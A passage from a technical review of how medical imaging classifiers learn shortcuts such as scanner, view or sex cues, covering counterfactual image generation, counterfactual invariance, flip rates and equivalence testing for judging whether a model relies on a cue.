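| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

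Rebalancing trains the model more often on rare combinations of disease and cue. Adversarial training penalises the model if a second classifier can recover the cue from the model's representation. Disentanglement penalises dependence, which can be measured with distance correlation or mutual information.

In the X-ray experiment, the ordinary model's AUROC was 0.79 both on CheXpert's standard test set and after the researchers removed the link from that set, but it fell to 0.46 when they reversed the link. A developer comparing only the first two scores would have found no sign of a shortcut.

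Simple rebalancing recovered most of the loss on X-rays, and adding distance correlation improved the result by only 0.01. But adding it made the patient's sex much harder to recover from the part of the representation used for the disease. A classifier did so with 67% accuracy after rebalancing alone and 54% after both, where guessing gives 50%. For the retinal scans, adding distance correlation made a larger difference, raising the AUROC on the reversed test from 0.90 to 0.98.

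All these methods depend on knowing which images contain the cue, so they can't protect against one that nobody has identified. The models also differed from typical diagnostic models in ways that may have made the shortcut easier to learn. Even the ordinary ones learned to predict both the disease and the cue, and each had to summarise an image in four numbers.

### From planted shortcuts to real ones

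Planted cues are often stronger and simpler than natural ones. A tag in a fixed position is easy for a model to learn, whereas the features that distinguish one hospital's images can combine differences in staining, scanning and patients. A method that detects a shortcut based on a tag in 95% of diseased images may therefore miss one based on a faint scanner pattern that is only somewhat more common in diseased images. Researchers can make a positive control more informative by varying how strongly the planted cue correlates with disease and reporting the weakest correlation at which their method still detects the shortcut.

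But natural cues may not always be less harmful than artificial ones. In the disentanglement benchmark, patient sex was the only natural cue of the three and the hardest to predict from the images, yet it caused the largest collapse in performance. Countermeasures also began to help at a weaker link between cue and disease for sex (70% to 85%) than for the artificial filter (about 90%). Fluid around the lungs was harder for these models to recognise than drusen, so a shortcut may have helped them more. How much a model relies on a cue probably depends on how difficult the disease is to recognise, as well as on the cue itself.

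Nearly complete links also occur outside experiments, as in the COVID-19 collections that took positive and negative images from different sources. Cramér's V can mislead developers who compare their own data with an experiment, because it stays low when a disease is rare. In the most unequal dataset that Zech and colleagues built, Mount Sinai supplied 99% of the pneumonia cases and the network learned to use the hospital, but V was only about 0.22 because both hospitals supplied many patients without pneumonia.

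These experiments measure how susceptible a model is to learning a shortcut, not how a particular product behaves. PathoROB trains new classifiers on an encoder, but a company may have built its product on the same encoder with data in which every hospital supplied similar proportions of each diagnosis. A low robustness index would then be a reason to test the product, but it wouldn't prove that the product uses the hospital as a shortcut. Rescanning the same slides on another scanner would test the finished product directly, though only for differences between hospitals that come from their scanners.

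A high index does not prove safety either. It depends on the tissue and hospitals in the benchmark, and a company can still train a classifier on data with a strong link that the benchmark did not include. PathoROB classifies small patches, whereas a product usually gives one result for a whole slide. Combining patches may cancel out random errors, but not an error caused by the hospital's signature, which every patch on the slide shares.

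## Generated counterfactual images

Generative models, which learn to produce realistic images from large collections, can change cues that are hard to edit by hand or vary with a second scan. They can turn a real image into a *counterfactual image*, which shows how the same patient's image would have looked if one factor, such as the scanner, had been different. The investigator then gives both images to the disease model and compares its outputs.

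### Infer, set and regenerate

Many of these generators use a *structural causal model*, a set of equations in which each variable depends on its direct causes and on an unexplained remainder. For an X-ray, the listed causes might be the scanner, the view, and the patient's age and sex. With the scanner as the only listed cause, the image is

*x* = *g*(*r*, *z*),

where *z* is the scanner and *r* is everything else that makes this image what it is, including the patient's anatomy, position and disease.

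To show a Philips X-ray as an Imaging Dynamics machine would have produced it, the software first infers *r* by running the generator backwards from the image with *z* set to Philips. It then sets *z* to Imaging Dynamics and runs the generator forwards with the same *r*.

If the generator has learned that Philips machines add 20 units of brightness to a pixel and Imaging Dynamics machines add none, a Philips pixel with a brightness of 130 has a remainder of 110. That is also its brightness in the counterfactual Imaging Dynamics image. Real generators replace the addition with a neural network and the single remainder with a long list of numbers inferred for the whole image. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) describes networks that can do this for detailed images.

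The disease model is *counterfactually invariant* to the scanner if its output stays the same for every value of *z*, provided the generated images are correct.

### Removing the disease and keeping the cue

An earlier method, *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023), edits images without causal equations. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into a clean picture step by step, trained on 487,680 chest X-rays. A text prompt guides the edit, such as "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a standard phrase for a normal X-ray.

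They then reversed the usual manipulation test by removing the disease from the image and keeping the cue. If the classifier still predicts disease, it must be relying on something else, unless the edit left signs of disease behind.

For COVID-19, the researchers trained one classifier on positive images from the Valencia region and negative images from Boston, and another on images only from the Valencia region. For pneumothorax, they trained one ordinary classifier and another that also had to outline the pneumothorax and any chest drain. The edited test images showed no disease, but the COVID-19 images kept the features of their source and the pneumothorax images kept the chest drain.

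| Classifier | Accuracy, real images | Accuracy, edited images |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, two sources | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19, one source | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax, ordinary | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax, with outlining | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The second classifier in each pair controls for bad edits, since it should also have failed if the edits had left the disease visible or added something that looked like it. The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the edited sets contain only negative cases. But the 5.5% and 76.0% figures both come from the same 2,774 edited images, and the difference between them is strong evidence that the first COVID-19 classifier used a shortcut.

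The researchers also used editing to create cases that are rare in practice. The real pneumothorax test set had only 16 images with a drain and no pneumothorax, and they generated more than 600 such images.

The diffusion model had itself learned that drains accompany pneumothorax, so when Pérez-García and colleagues used an existing method guided only by a text prompt, removing the pneumothorax could also remove the drain. They therefore marked one region to change and another to preserve. This works for a drain or a letter on the image, but not for a cue that covers the whole image, such as scanner texture.

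### Changing the scanner

Stammel and colleagues used a structural causal model to predict how pneumonia classifiers would perform on another manufacturer's X-rays, a task at which simple brightness and contrast edits had done poorly. They trained a generator on PadChest images from both manufacturers, with each image's scanner and the patient's recorded sex but not the diagnosis. They then gave one manufacturer's test images the look of the other's and compared the change in each classifier's performance with the change on real images. These are the correlations between the two changes:

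| Factor changed | Generated images | Best simple edit |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Recorded sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.44 |

Tests on the generated images correctly predicted that average precision would fall on Philips images and rise on Imaging Dynamics images. Average precision is 1 when every pneumonia case ranks above every other image. For the size of the fall, the average error was 0.017 with the generated images, compared with at least 0.041 with the simple edits. For the rise, the generated images did no better than blurring, with errors of 0.032 and 0.031 respectively.

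The correlation of 0.93 is limited evidence about individual classifiers, because the 18 classifiers formed two groups of nine, one for each direction of change. Any method that predicts both directions will produce a high correlation. Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of classifiers, was only 0.49. Sorting the classifiers into the right groups and guessing the order within each would give about 0.53. The test therefore seems able to predict how a change of scanner will affect classifiers of this kind, but this result doesn't show that it can identify which classifier will handle the change best.

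The method was less accurate for mammograms. Stammel and colleagues trained breast density classifiers on images from one scanner and tested them on images from three others. The generated images predicted the direction of the change in performance in 96% of cases, but the correlation was 0.69 and they underestimated some drops.

### Changing the view

In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) planted a shortcut and checked whether generated images could reveal it. They pretrained a generator called RadCF on 223,414 X-rays from CheXpert and adapted it to NIH images. RadCF can convert images between AP and PA views while holding age, sex and the presence of fluid around the lungs at their recorded values.

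The researchers then selected NIH X-rays to link fluid with the PA view, the opposite of the usual hospital pattern, at ten increasing levels of strength. At the strongest level, 81.0% of PA images showed fluid, compared with 0.6% of AP images. At each level, they trained classifiers to detect fluid, then changed the view of every test image and measured the flip rate.

The flip rate rose from 11% at the weakest level to 47% at the strongest. AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so it would not have revealed the shortcut. Mirroring, shifting or recolouring the images slightly did not produce the same rise, so the classifiers were not simply becoming more sensitive to any change.

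In a second experiment, Xing and colleagues compared ways of preventing the shortcut. These are the flip rates after a change of view:

| Training method | Weakest bias | Intermediate bias | Strongest bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 0.070 | 0.253 | 0.593 |
| Repeating rare combinations | 0.214 | 0.307 | 0.468 |
| Ordinary random edits | 0.088 | 0.263 | 0.655 |
| Adding generated images with the other view | 0.085 | 0.101 | 0.115 |

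Under the strongest bias, adding generated images cut the flip rate from 0.593 to 0.115 without lowering the AUROC on real images (0.703 before and 0.712 after). The 0.593 figure has a large standard deviation (0.197 across five training runs), which may explain why it differs from the 47% in the first experiment.

Faults in the generator can't easily explain the rise in flip rates. If the generator often damaged the signs of fluid when it changed the view, many predictions should also have flipped at the weakest bias, where the rate was only 0.070. Some bias remained even at that level, since 17.9% of PA images and 9.9% of AP images showed fluid.

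The evidence for the countermeasure is weaker. Xing and colleagues used one version of RadCF to make the training images and another to test the classifiers, so that a classifier couldn't pass just by learning the first version's quirks. But the two versions are closely related and may share some quirks. Testing on real X-rays with the planted link reversed would have been more convincing.

### Changing age and sex

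Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, generated 16 versions of each patient's X-ray, covering two sexes and eight ages from 20 to 90. They averaged the classifier's 16 predictions:

*p̄* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*₁₆) / 16.

Because an average can hide large differences between versions, the method also reports the flip rate and the error on each patient's worst versions.

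The team tested classifiers for fluid around the lungs on 5,180 studies from CheXpert and 28,189 from MIMIC-CXR. They introduced three kinds of bias, each at three strengths. One added a fixed amount to female patients' log odds, and the other two came from training on data in which sex or age was associated with the disease. A good measure of error should rise with each of the nine increases in bias.

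| Training and test data | Steps detected, ordinary error | Steps detected, error of averaged predictions |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert only | 6.33 | 8.33 |
| MIMIC-CXR only | 7.00 | 8.33 |
| Trained on CheXpert, tested on MIMIC-CXR | 6.66 | 8.00 |

The counts are averages over three repetitions. Averaging predictions over generated versions detected more of the increases in bias in all three settings, but counting steps does not measure how large each increase in error was.

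The flip rate can be calculated without diagnoses, but it is hard to interpret for a single classifier and more useful for comparing several. For classifiers trained on CheXpert and tested on MIMIC-CXR, it was 14.3% before Ibrahim and colleagues introduced any bias. It rose to only 15.8% with the strongest sex bias in training and 17.4% with the strongest age bias. Most of the flips therefore had another cause, such as the original classifier's use of age and sex, or unintended changes to the images.

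Using a generator to change the sex shown in an image can also alter several features at once, because the generator learns whatever distinguishes images recorded as male from those recorded as female. This can include breast tissue over the lower lungs and chest shape, as well as differences in equipment or positioning if hospitals image men and women differently. Stammel and colleagues caution that the sex changes in their generated images may combine anatomical, acquisition and shortcut cues.

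The causal model also affects which image features change with sex. Ibrahim and colleagues listed lung size as a separate cause of the image, so their generator should hold it fixed when sex changes. The generator that Stammel and colleagues used had no such variable and could change lung size along with sex. If a prediction flips, something associated with recorded sex affected it, but the test doesn't show what that was or whether it was medically relevant.

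### When the disease changes too

The main objection to these tests is that a generator learns from the same kind of data as the disease model, so it may learn the same spurious correlation. Suppose that, in the earlier example, Philips machines add only 15 units of brightness, and the other 5 are there because Philips patients more often have a lung infection. A generator given only the scanner label will treat all 20 units as the scanner's effect. Editing an image to look as if it came from another scanner will then also remove some signs of infection. If a sound classifier lowers its score in response, it will seem to rely on the scanner.

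Stammel and colleagues' data had this kind of imbalance. Pneumonia appeared in 6.1% of the Philips test images and 2.0% of the Imaging Dynamics ones, and the generator had no information about diagnoses. With so few cases in either group, the effect was probably slight. The method is least dependable when every positive image comes from one source, which is also when shortcuts are most likely. The effect could then be severe, because no image would show what the disease looks like on the other source's equipment.

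*Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) proves that ordinary image collections almost never determine a unique counterfactual. Two generators can reproduce the same collection equally well and still disagree about how a particular patient's image would have changed. More data of the same kind won't resolve the disagreement, so investigators have to choose between the generators by making assumptions, for example that no unrecorded factor affects both the scanner and the disease.

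Unintended changes are common. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used text prompts to add diseases to X-rays, and two radiology readers assessed 800 of the edited images. For most prompts that requested a disease other than an enlarged heart, 35% to 50% of the images showed an enlarged heart anyway. The figure was 92% for prompts requesting fluid in the lungs, which often accompanies heart disease.

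Cooke and colleagues found that adding one disease to images raised four existing models' scores for other diseases, and they interpreted this as shortcut learning. But some of the higher scores for an enlarged heart may have been correct.

*Beyond Target Scores* (Zhou, 2026) measured how editing images to add fluid around the lungs changed a classifier's scores for 14 other findings. The median change was 0.46, and changes tended to be larger for findings more closely associated with fluid in the data. Constraining the edits to limit these changes reduced the median to 0.20 with little loss of control over the fluid. However, the same classifier guided the edits and scored them, so the measurements could have missed changes that the classifier doesn't detect.

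A generator trained on biased data can still produce useful training images. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) trained generators on X-rays with an artificial correlation between sex and fluid around the lungs, then used them to produce more images of the rare combinations of the two. Adding these images to the training data improved classifiers' performance on unbiased test images at every level of bias, so the generators had at least partly separated the two factors. This doesn't establish that the images are suitable for a manipulation test, which requires the disease to stay the same in each image, because training images can help on average even if some of them are wrong.

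### Checking the generated images

*Reconstruction* sets the factor to the value it already has, so the output should match the original. Xing and colleagues found that a generator whose image encoder was trained only on CheXpert distorted NIH images around the lungs even when they requested no change. Adapting the encoder reduced the error from 0.092 to 0.015, where 0 means the images are identical.

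The reconstructed image can also serve as a sham edit. Comparing the edited image with the reconstruction rather than the original can remove much of the effect of passing an image through the generator.

A *reversibility* test changes the factor, then changes it back. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) proposes repeating this cycle to expose errors that a single pass might hide.

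Neither check can show that the disease stayed the same. In the pixel example, the faulty generator subtracts 20 and later adds 20, so it passes both checks perfectly even though 5 of those units belonged to the infection. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a generator always returning the original image would also get perfect scores.

Investigators therefore use separate classifiers to check that the chosen factor changed and the disease did not. After Xing and colleagues changed the view, a view classifier recognised the new view in 99.6% of images, but the fluid classifiers' results matched the original status in only 72.6%. Some of these mismatches may be classifier errors. The researchers had trained a separate fluid classifier for each view, so changing the view also changed which classifier was used. When they changed the age,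 which usually left the same classifier in place, the results matched in 82.7% of images.

The measured success rate can depend heavily on the choice of classifier. When Xing and colleagues tried to add or remove the fluid itself, the success rate for the same images ranged from 32.0% to 47.2% across six public classifiers. A checking classifier may also use the same shortcut as the model under test, in which case it could count a change in the cue as a change in the disease.

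Radiologists can judge the disease directly, but they may not see the fine texture that a scanner test changes. Readers in the study by Cooke and colleagues judged 93% of the edited images realistic. They saw no real images, so it is unclear how many of those they would have called realistic. A better study would mix in real images and have readers judge whether the disease looks the same in the original and edited versions. Stammel and colleagues list radiologist evaluation as future work.

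### When a generated test is worth having

When practical, rescanning a slide or reconstructing stored CT data is better than generating a counterfactual image. For a position marker, a simple edit changes less of the image and is easier to inspect.

Generated images are most useful for cues that affect a whole X-ray, such as its view or the manufacturer's processing, and for combinations that are rare in real patients. The generator needs training images from the target scanner, with accurate records of which scanner produced each one. It doesn't necessarily need diagnoses for those images, which makes the approach attractive to a hospital that has a new scanner but few labelled cases. A hospital with enough labelled images can measure performance on the new scanner directly, but that won't separate the scanner's effect from differences between patients.

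A large change in the model's output is most convincing if it goes in the direction that the training data would predict and doesn't also occur with the reconstructed images. That result would justify a small study with real pairs, such as X-rays of patients who needed imaging on two machines anyway. The pairs would also show whether the generated change resembles the real one. A small change in the output is less informative, because the generator may have failed to alter the part of the cue that the model uses.

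## When a passed test is sufficient

When a model's output barely changes after an edit to a cue, the model may not rely on that cue, or the test may have been too weak to detect that it does. To tell which, investigators need to define what counts as not relying on a cue and know what the test has to cover.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, provide such a definition. Let X(z) be the image a patient would have had if the cue Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

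f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

For the portable-machine cue, this means that each patient would get the same score from a portable film as from one taken in the radiology department, not just that the average scores would match.

The implications of invariance depend on whether the disease affects the image or the image affects the label. Suppose the pneumonia labels come from a laboratory test. The infection causes the shadow on the X-ray, so a model that predicts pneumonia from the shadow infers a cause from its effect. Veitch and colleagues call this the *anti-causal* case. Pneumonia and the use of portable machines may be correlated because of a common cause, such as frailty, which makes people more prone to infection and less able to stand. The correlation may also come from selection, for example if a dataset takes most of its portable films from a COVID-19 ward. In the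 *causal* case, the image affects the label, as when a radiologist's reading of the X-ray becomes the label.

In the anti-causal case, every invariant model has a property that investigators can check without editing any images. Its output is independent of the cue once the label is known:

f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

The scores have the same distribution on portable films as on other films, both among patients with pneumonia and among patients without it. In the causal case, if the association is due to a common cause and not to selection, the scores should instead have the same distribution on both machines overall.

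These two properties usually conflict. If 30% of patients imaged on portable machines have pneumonia and 10% of other patients do, a model that recognises pneumonia well will give higher scores to portable films overall, so it can have the first property but not the second.

Choosing the wrong property can do harm. Veitch and colleagues trained language models on product reviews, with a penalty for violating one property or the other. On anti-causal data with an artificial cue, the matching penalty cut the share of predictions that flipped when the cue changed to 1.4%. With the other penalty, the share was 2.8% at best, and accuracy fell. On real anti-causal reviews, the wrong penalty made the models more sensitive to the cue.

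### Why ordinary data cannot close the gap

A model can have the anti-causal property without being invariant, because the property only describes rates across groups of patients, not whether each patient's result would stay the same. Suppose a model flags one half of all healthy patients if they have a portable film and the other half if they don't. If the choice of machine is unrelated to which half a patient belongs to, the false alarm rate is 50% on both machines, yet switching machines would reverse every healthy patient's result. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, use a similar construction and prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often a model's outputs would change if the cue changed.

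The observed rates narrow the possible range for the share of patients who would get the same result on both machines, but often not by much. If a model flags 30% of healthy patients on each machine, the two flagged groups could be the same people or have nobody in common, so that share could be anywhere from 40% to 100% of healthy patients.

An invariant model can also fail the check. Hospitals use portable machines for their sickest patients, so pneumonia on portable films is often more extensive. A model that used only the lungs would give those patients higher scores than other patients with pneumonia. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards too much information when a common cause links the cue with the clinical content, as severity does here.

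Data from more hospitals can't solve the problem, because each image still shows a patient with only one version of the cue. More hospitals may not help identify which features are spurious either. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that, in the setting it studies, identifying them is impossible if the cue has the same association with the label in every data source. One condition that guarantees identification requires at least one more data source than there are independent spurious features, so meeting it with ten such features would take at least 11 hospitals with suitably different associations.

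A manipulation test can supply the missing comparison, a second version of the same patient's image. But even a perfect test will rarely show that a model is exactly invariant to the cue. Fawkes and Evans prove that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function is invariant to a cue only if it uses nothing that the cue affects. A scanner affects every pixel, so the only model exactly invariant to it may be one that gives every patient the same score. Investigators therefore have to decide how much change in the score they will tolerate.

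### What invariance implies about performance

Veitch and colleagues also prove that, in the anti-causal case, the invariant model with the smallest average error at the training hospital is the best invariant model at a new hospital, provided the two hospitals differ only in how strongly the cue is associated with the disease. This means that the disease and the machines affect images in the same way at both hospitals, and the same share of patients is ill.

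The proof works because an invariant model uses only the part of the image that the cue doesn't affect. That part has the same relationship to the disease at both hospitals, so any invariant model has the same average error at both. The causal case needs further assumptions, including that the association between cue and label is purely spurious.

Few pairs of hospitals meet these conditions. The theorem doesn't cover a hospital with more pneumonia, milder cases or a different definition of the disease. It also doesn't show that an invariant model is accurate.

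### The claim and its conditions

A passed manipulation test can support the claim that the tested version of a model does not depend on a particular cue by more than a specified margin in the patients tested. The claim is justified only if the test meets several conditions, and a model that relies on the cue can pass if even one is not met.

For a passed test to be sufficient, the edit must change the cue and nothing else. If the edit leaves the cue in place, even a model that relies on it will pass. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) used generative software to replace the backgrounds of photographs, but only 14% to 43% of the edits that an automatic checker accepted had switched the type of background. Side effects of an edit can also hide a model's reliance on the cue. If removing a marker lowers the model's score by 0.10 and the smear left behind raises it by 0.10, the model appears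 to ignore the marker.

*Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) counts an edit as valid only if the software produces a usable image, makes the requested change, changes nothing else and leaves no artefacts. The success rate is calculated over all attempts, including failed ones. The rate for each criterion can be much higher than this joint rate. If 10% of edits don't make the requested change, a different 10% change something else and a further 10% leave artefacts, each of these criteria has a 90% success rate but only 70% of the edits are valid.

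Investigators can correct for bad edits among those they accept. Suppose an audit shows that at most 20% of the accepted edits are bad, and the flip rate among all accepted edits is at most 2%. In the worst case, every flip came from a good edit, so the flip rate among good edits is at most 2% / (1 − 0.20) = 2.5%. Alavi uses this correction for edits that alter the content a model is supposed to recognise. It also works for edits that fail to change the cue, provided the auditors count those as bad.

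The edited images must also be realistic, because a passed test is used to make a claim about real patients. A model might ignore a crisp letter pasted in by software and still respond to the slightly blurred lead marker it learned from real films. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) disagrees, arguing that clinical plausibility isn't a prerequisite because an audit examines the classifier's decision rather than the disease. That is reasonable when the aim is instead to find any change that would reverse a decision.

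The test must cover the values the cue takes in practice. A model may ignore moderate noise but raise its scores at the noise level of the hospital's oldest scanner, and a test that adds only moderate noise would miss this. Similarly, a test that tries only the "R" marker would miss a model's response to "L".

The edit must be made before any processing step that the cue can affect. In the earlier normalisation example, a bright metal marker sets the maximum brightness and darkens the lungs. Erasing the marker after normalisation leaves the lungs dark, so a model that uses this darkness would pass, even though its output would change if the marker had been missing from the start. Similarly, in brain MRI, an edit made after skull-stripping would miss any effect of the scanner on where the software cuts.

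Finally, the test must include ill patients, healthy patients and patients near the decision threshold. Suppose a cue adds 1 to every patient's log odds. A score of 0.02 rises to 0.05 and a score of 0.98 rises to 0.99, but a score of 0.40 rises to 0.64. A test set of obvious cases would show only small changes, and no scores would cross a threshold of 0.50. Testing only healthy patients is not enough either, because a cue that lowers scores barely changes those already close to zero.

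### Broader claims that a pass cannot support

A pass does not show that the model uses signs of disease, because a model that relies on the dataset's characteristic border could pass every test of the position marker. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) likewise notes that tests for known shortcuts show that a model avoids those shortcuts, but not that it uses meaningful features.

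A pass also doesn't show that the model will work at another hospital, which may have different patients, a different disease prevalence or images that the model can't interpret. It doesn't show that the model will be well calibrated there either. Phuntsho and colleagues found evidence on calibration or uncertainty in only 10 of the 705 studies they reviewed (1.4%).

Alavi derives an upper bound on the error rate for any mixture of the original images and validly edited ones. The bound is the sum of the measured error, the flip rate corrected for bad edits, and an allowance for sampling error. In a test on bird photographs, it held in all 20 cases but was loose, at 7.8% to 8.9% when the measured error was 1.6% to 1.8%. The bound doesn't cover cues that nobody edited or several edits at once, and it assumes that the edits passing the check come from a representative set of images. An external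 hospital is likely to differ in ways that no edit imitated.

### Unlisted and interacting cues

A model's prediction can stay the same when one cue is removed because other cues still support it. Suppose a healthy patient's anatomy gives log odds of −1.5, and the marker, the texture and the border of the image each add 1.

| Cues left in the image | Log odds | Probability | Result at a threshold of 0.5 |
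|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.5 | 0.82 | Flagged |
| Any two | 0.5 | 0.62 | Flagged |
| Any one | −0.5 | 0.38 | Cleared |
| None | −1.5 | 0.18 | Cleared |

Removing any single cue leaves the patient flagged, so testing the three cues separately would produce no flips, even though together they are the only reason for the false alarm. The problem shows up in the log odds, which fall by 1 in each test.

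Alavi observed this effect in networks trained to tell cats from dogs in images with eight artificial cues. A test based on flips in the predicted label found none of the cues in three of five training runs, while one based on changes in the log odds found all eight. Investigators should therefore record the model's continuous score whenever they can, even if doctors see only a yes or no.

Investigators who compare continuous scores can still miss a cue that matters only in combination with another. For example, a model's output might change with a marker's style on grainy portable films but not on any others. Eight cues, each present or absent, make 256 combinations, but investigators can start with the 28 pairs and the combinations that real equipment produces.

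Researchers can test only the cues they have listed. In *MIMM-X*, Fay et al. (2025) planted an association between sex and fluid around the lungs, and they point out that two other factors that naturally accompany the fluid could still act as shortcuts. Controlling the planted cue does not remove these other factors.

A pass also applies only to the version of the model tested, because removing one shortcut can strengthen another. Alavi trained the cat-and-dog networks to ignore four of the eight cues. Accuracy then fell by 42 percentage points on images in which those four cues pointed to the right animal and the other four to the wrong one, because the first four no longer offset the others. Developers who retrain a model to remove one shortcut should therefore repeat the tests it had already passed.

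### Measuring the change

An average of the changes in score can hide reliance on a cue, and so can some common statistical tests.

Suppose adding a marker raises the scores of 100 patients from 0.45 to 0.55 and lowers the scores of another 100 from 0.55 to 0.45. The mean change is zero, so a paired t-test, which checks for a nonzero mean change, detects no effect. The distribution of scores is also the same before and after the edit. But the mean absolute change is 0.10, and at a threshold of 0.50 every patient's result flips.

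In *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025) use a paired t-test to check whether chest X-ray models are invariant to patients' self-reported race, which they change with a generative model. For continuous scores, they prefer the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test because scores with the same mean can differ in spread. That test compares whole distributions, so it would also detect no difference if applied directly to the scores in the marker example.

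On artificial data where the correct answer was known, Ma and colleagues' method flagged 96.1% of the classifiers that depended on the attribute and 22.0% of those that were nearly invariant to it. On two chest X-ray collections, it flagged about 96% of the most biased classifiers and 15% of the least biased. Some of the least biased classifiers may have been flagged correctly, since they were not perfectly invariant. The X-ray results are weaker evidence than those from artificial data, because the researchers used their own generative model's representation to decide how biased each classifier was.

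*McNemar's test* checks whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other. If *b* patients change from healthy to ill and *c* change from ill to healthy, the statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

With 18 flips towards illness and 6 away from it, the statistic is 144 / 24 = 6, and the p-value is about 0.014. This is good evidence that the cue shifts the model's predictions towards illness. With 12 flips each way, the statistic is zero, even though the same number of patients changed class. Reports should therefore include both the test result and the flip rate.

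McNemar's test requires each patient's two results to be linked. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of language models, kept the results for each condition but not the links between them, so it couldn't use the test. Saving every score with a patient identifier avoids this problem.

The result also depends on the choice of sham edit. Alavi first used simple pixel changes as shams, and the test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 irrelevant edits as shortcuts. When the shams were instead irrelevant edits of the same kind as the real ones, such as swapping one background for another of the same type, the test confirmed none.

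### Showing that a change is small enough

A difference that is not statistically significant doesn't count as a pass. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that such a result may mean there is no effect, or that the study had too few subjects or too much variation to detect one. The mistake is common in medicine. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 67% of them, the researchers inferred equivalence from a non-significant difference, and only 23% used a suitable test with a preset margin.

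*Equivalence testing* reverses the burden of proof. The investigator first chooses an equivalence margin δ, the largest change that is too small to matter. The test then assumes that the true mean change is at least δ in either direction, which the data must contradict for the model to pass. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) shows that, with two one-sided tests at the 5% level, the model passes if the 90% confidence interval for the mean change lies entirely between −δ and +δ.

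Suppose the margin is 0.03, the observed mean change is 0.01, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.08. These are the results for two sample sizes:

| Patients | 90% confidence interval | Significant difference | Equivalent within 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.017 to 0.037 | No | Not shown |
| 100 | −0.003 to 0.023 | No | Yes |

Both studies would report "no significant difference", but only the larger one rules out a mean change of 0.03.

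If the true mean change is zero, the number of patients needed for an 80% chance of passing is roughly

*n* = 8.6 × (*s* / δ)²,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the changes. With *s* = 0.08 and δ = 0.03, this gives about 61 patients. Halving the margin to 0.015 raises the number to about 244.

Because opposite changes can cancel in the mean, investigators also need a limit on the flip rate or on the share of patients whose scores move by more than the margin. If the true flip rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no flips in *n* independent patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result:

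*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

With no flips in 300 patients, the 95% upper bound on the flip rate is about 1%. A single flip would raise it to about 1.6%. The bound assumes that the patients are independent, so it doesn't apply to 300 patches from ten slides. It is also much weaker for subgroups. If only 30 of the 300 patients were near the threshold and none of them flipped, the upper bound for those patients would be 9.5%.

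Retraining tests need a different calculation because results vary from one training run to the next. Knopov and Shvai re-examined a comparison of two training methods, each run twice, whose average AUROCs were within 0.006 of each other. Given the variation between runs, a study of that size had only about a 3% chance of showing equivalence within 0.01. An 80% chance would have required about 12 runs per method, even if the methods were identical. Adding test images reduces the noise from the choice of images but not the variation between runs.

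Choosing the margin is a medical decision. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* says of drug trials that researchers should specify and justify the margin beforehand, and that patients and clinicians may disagree about what difference matters. For an imaging model, one approach is to choose the margin based on how many patients' results could change. If no score moves by more than 0.05, only patients who score within 0.05 of the threshold can get a different result. If 4% of a hospital's patients score in that range, the hospital can decide whether changing up to 4% of its results would be acceptable.

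Some studies derive the margin from the data instead. *nnSAM2* (2025), which measures back muscles in medical scans, reports both expert-set margins and the smallest margin its data would support, and describes the latter as more objective. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) takes the stricter view that a margin found this way shows which effects the data exclude but does not establish equivalence. The stricter view suits a safety test better because a small, noisy study will support only a large margin, and support from the data does not make that margin safe for patients.

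### Cues that are partly clinical

Full invariance is the wrong goal when a cue affects how visible the disease is. Suppose 10% of patients have a small lung nodule, half of all patients are scanned on a sharp scanner, and the nodule is visible only on that scanner. A model that flags visible nodules finds half of the nodules and raises no false alarms. But it isn't invariant, because moving a patient with a nodule from the sharp scanner to the blurrier one would change the result. The best invariant model gives every patient a 10% probability of having a nodule. Veitch and colleagues use an equivalent example to prove that the best invariant model can be worse than one that uses information affected by the cue.

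A fair test of the scanner's effect would therefore use nodules that radiologists can see in both versions of the image. If the score falls only when the nodule is no longer visible, the model has lost real information and did not necessarily rely on the scanner's texture.

A model may also need a cue to interpret the anatomy. The heart looks larger on an AP film, so an outline that suggests an enlarged heart on a PA film may be normal on an AP film. A good model's output should therefore change if an investigator changes the apparent view but keeps the heart outline fixed. The diagnosis should stay the same if the investigator also changes everything else that the view affects, including the size of the outline.

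Whether a cue is a nuisance can also depend on the model's purpose. The chest drains that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues studied show that a doctor has already treated the patient. Software that searches an archive for past cases of pneumothorax could reasonably use them, but software meant to alert doctors to untreated cases should not.

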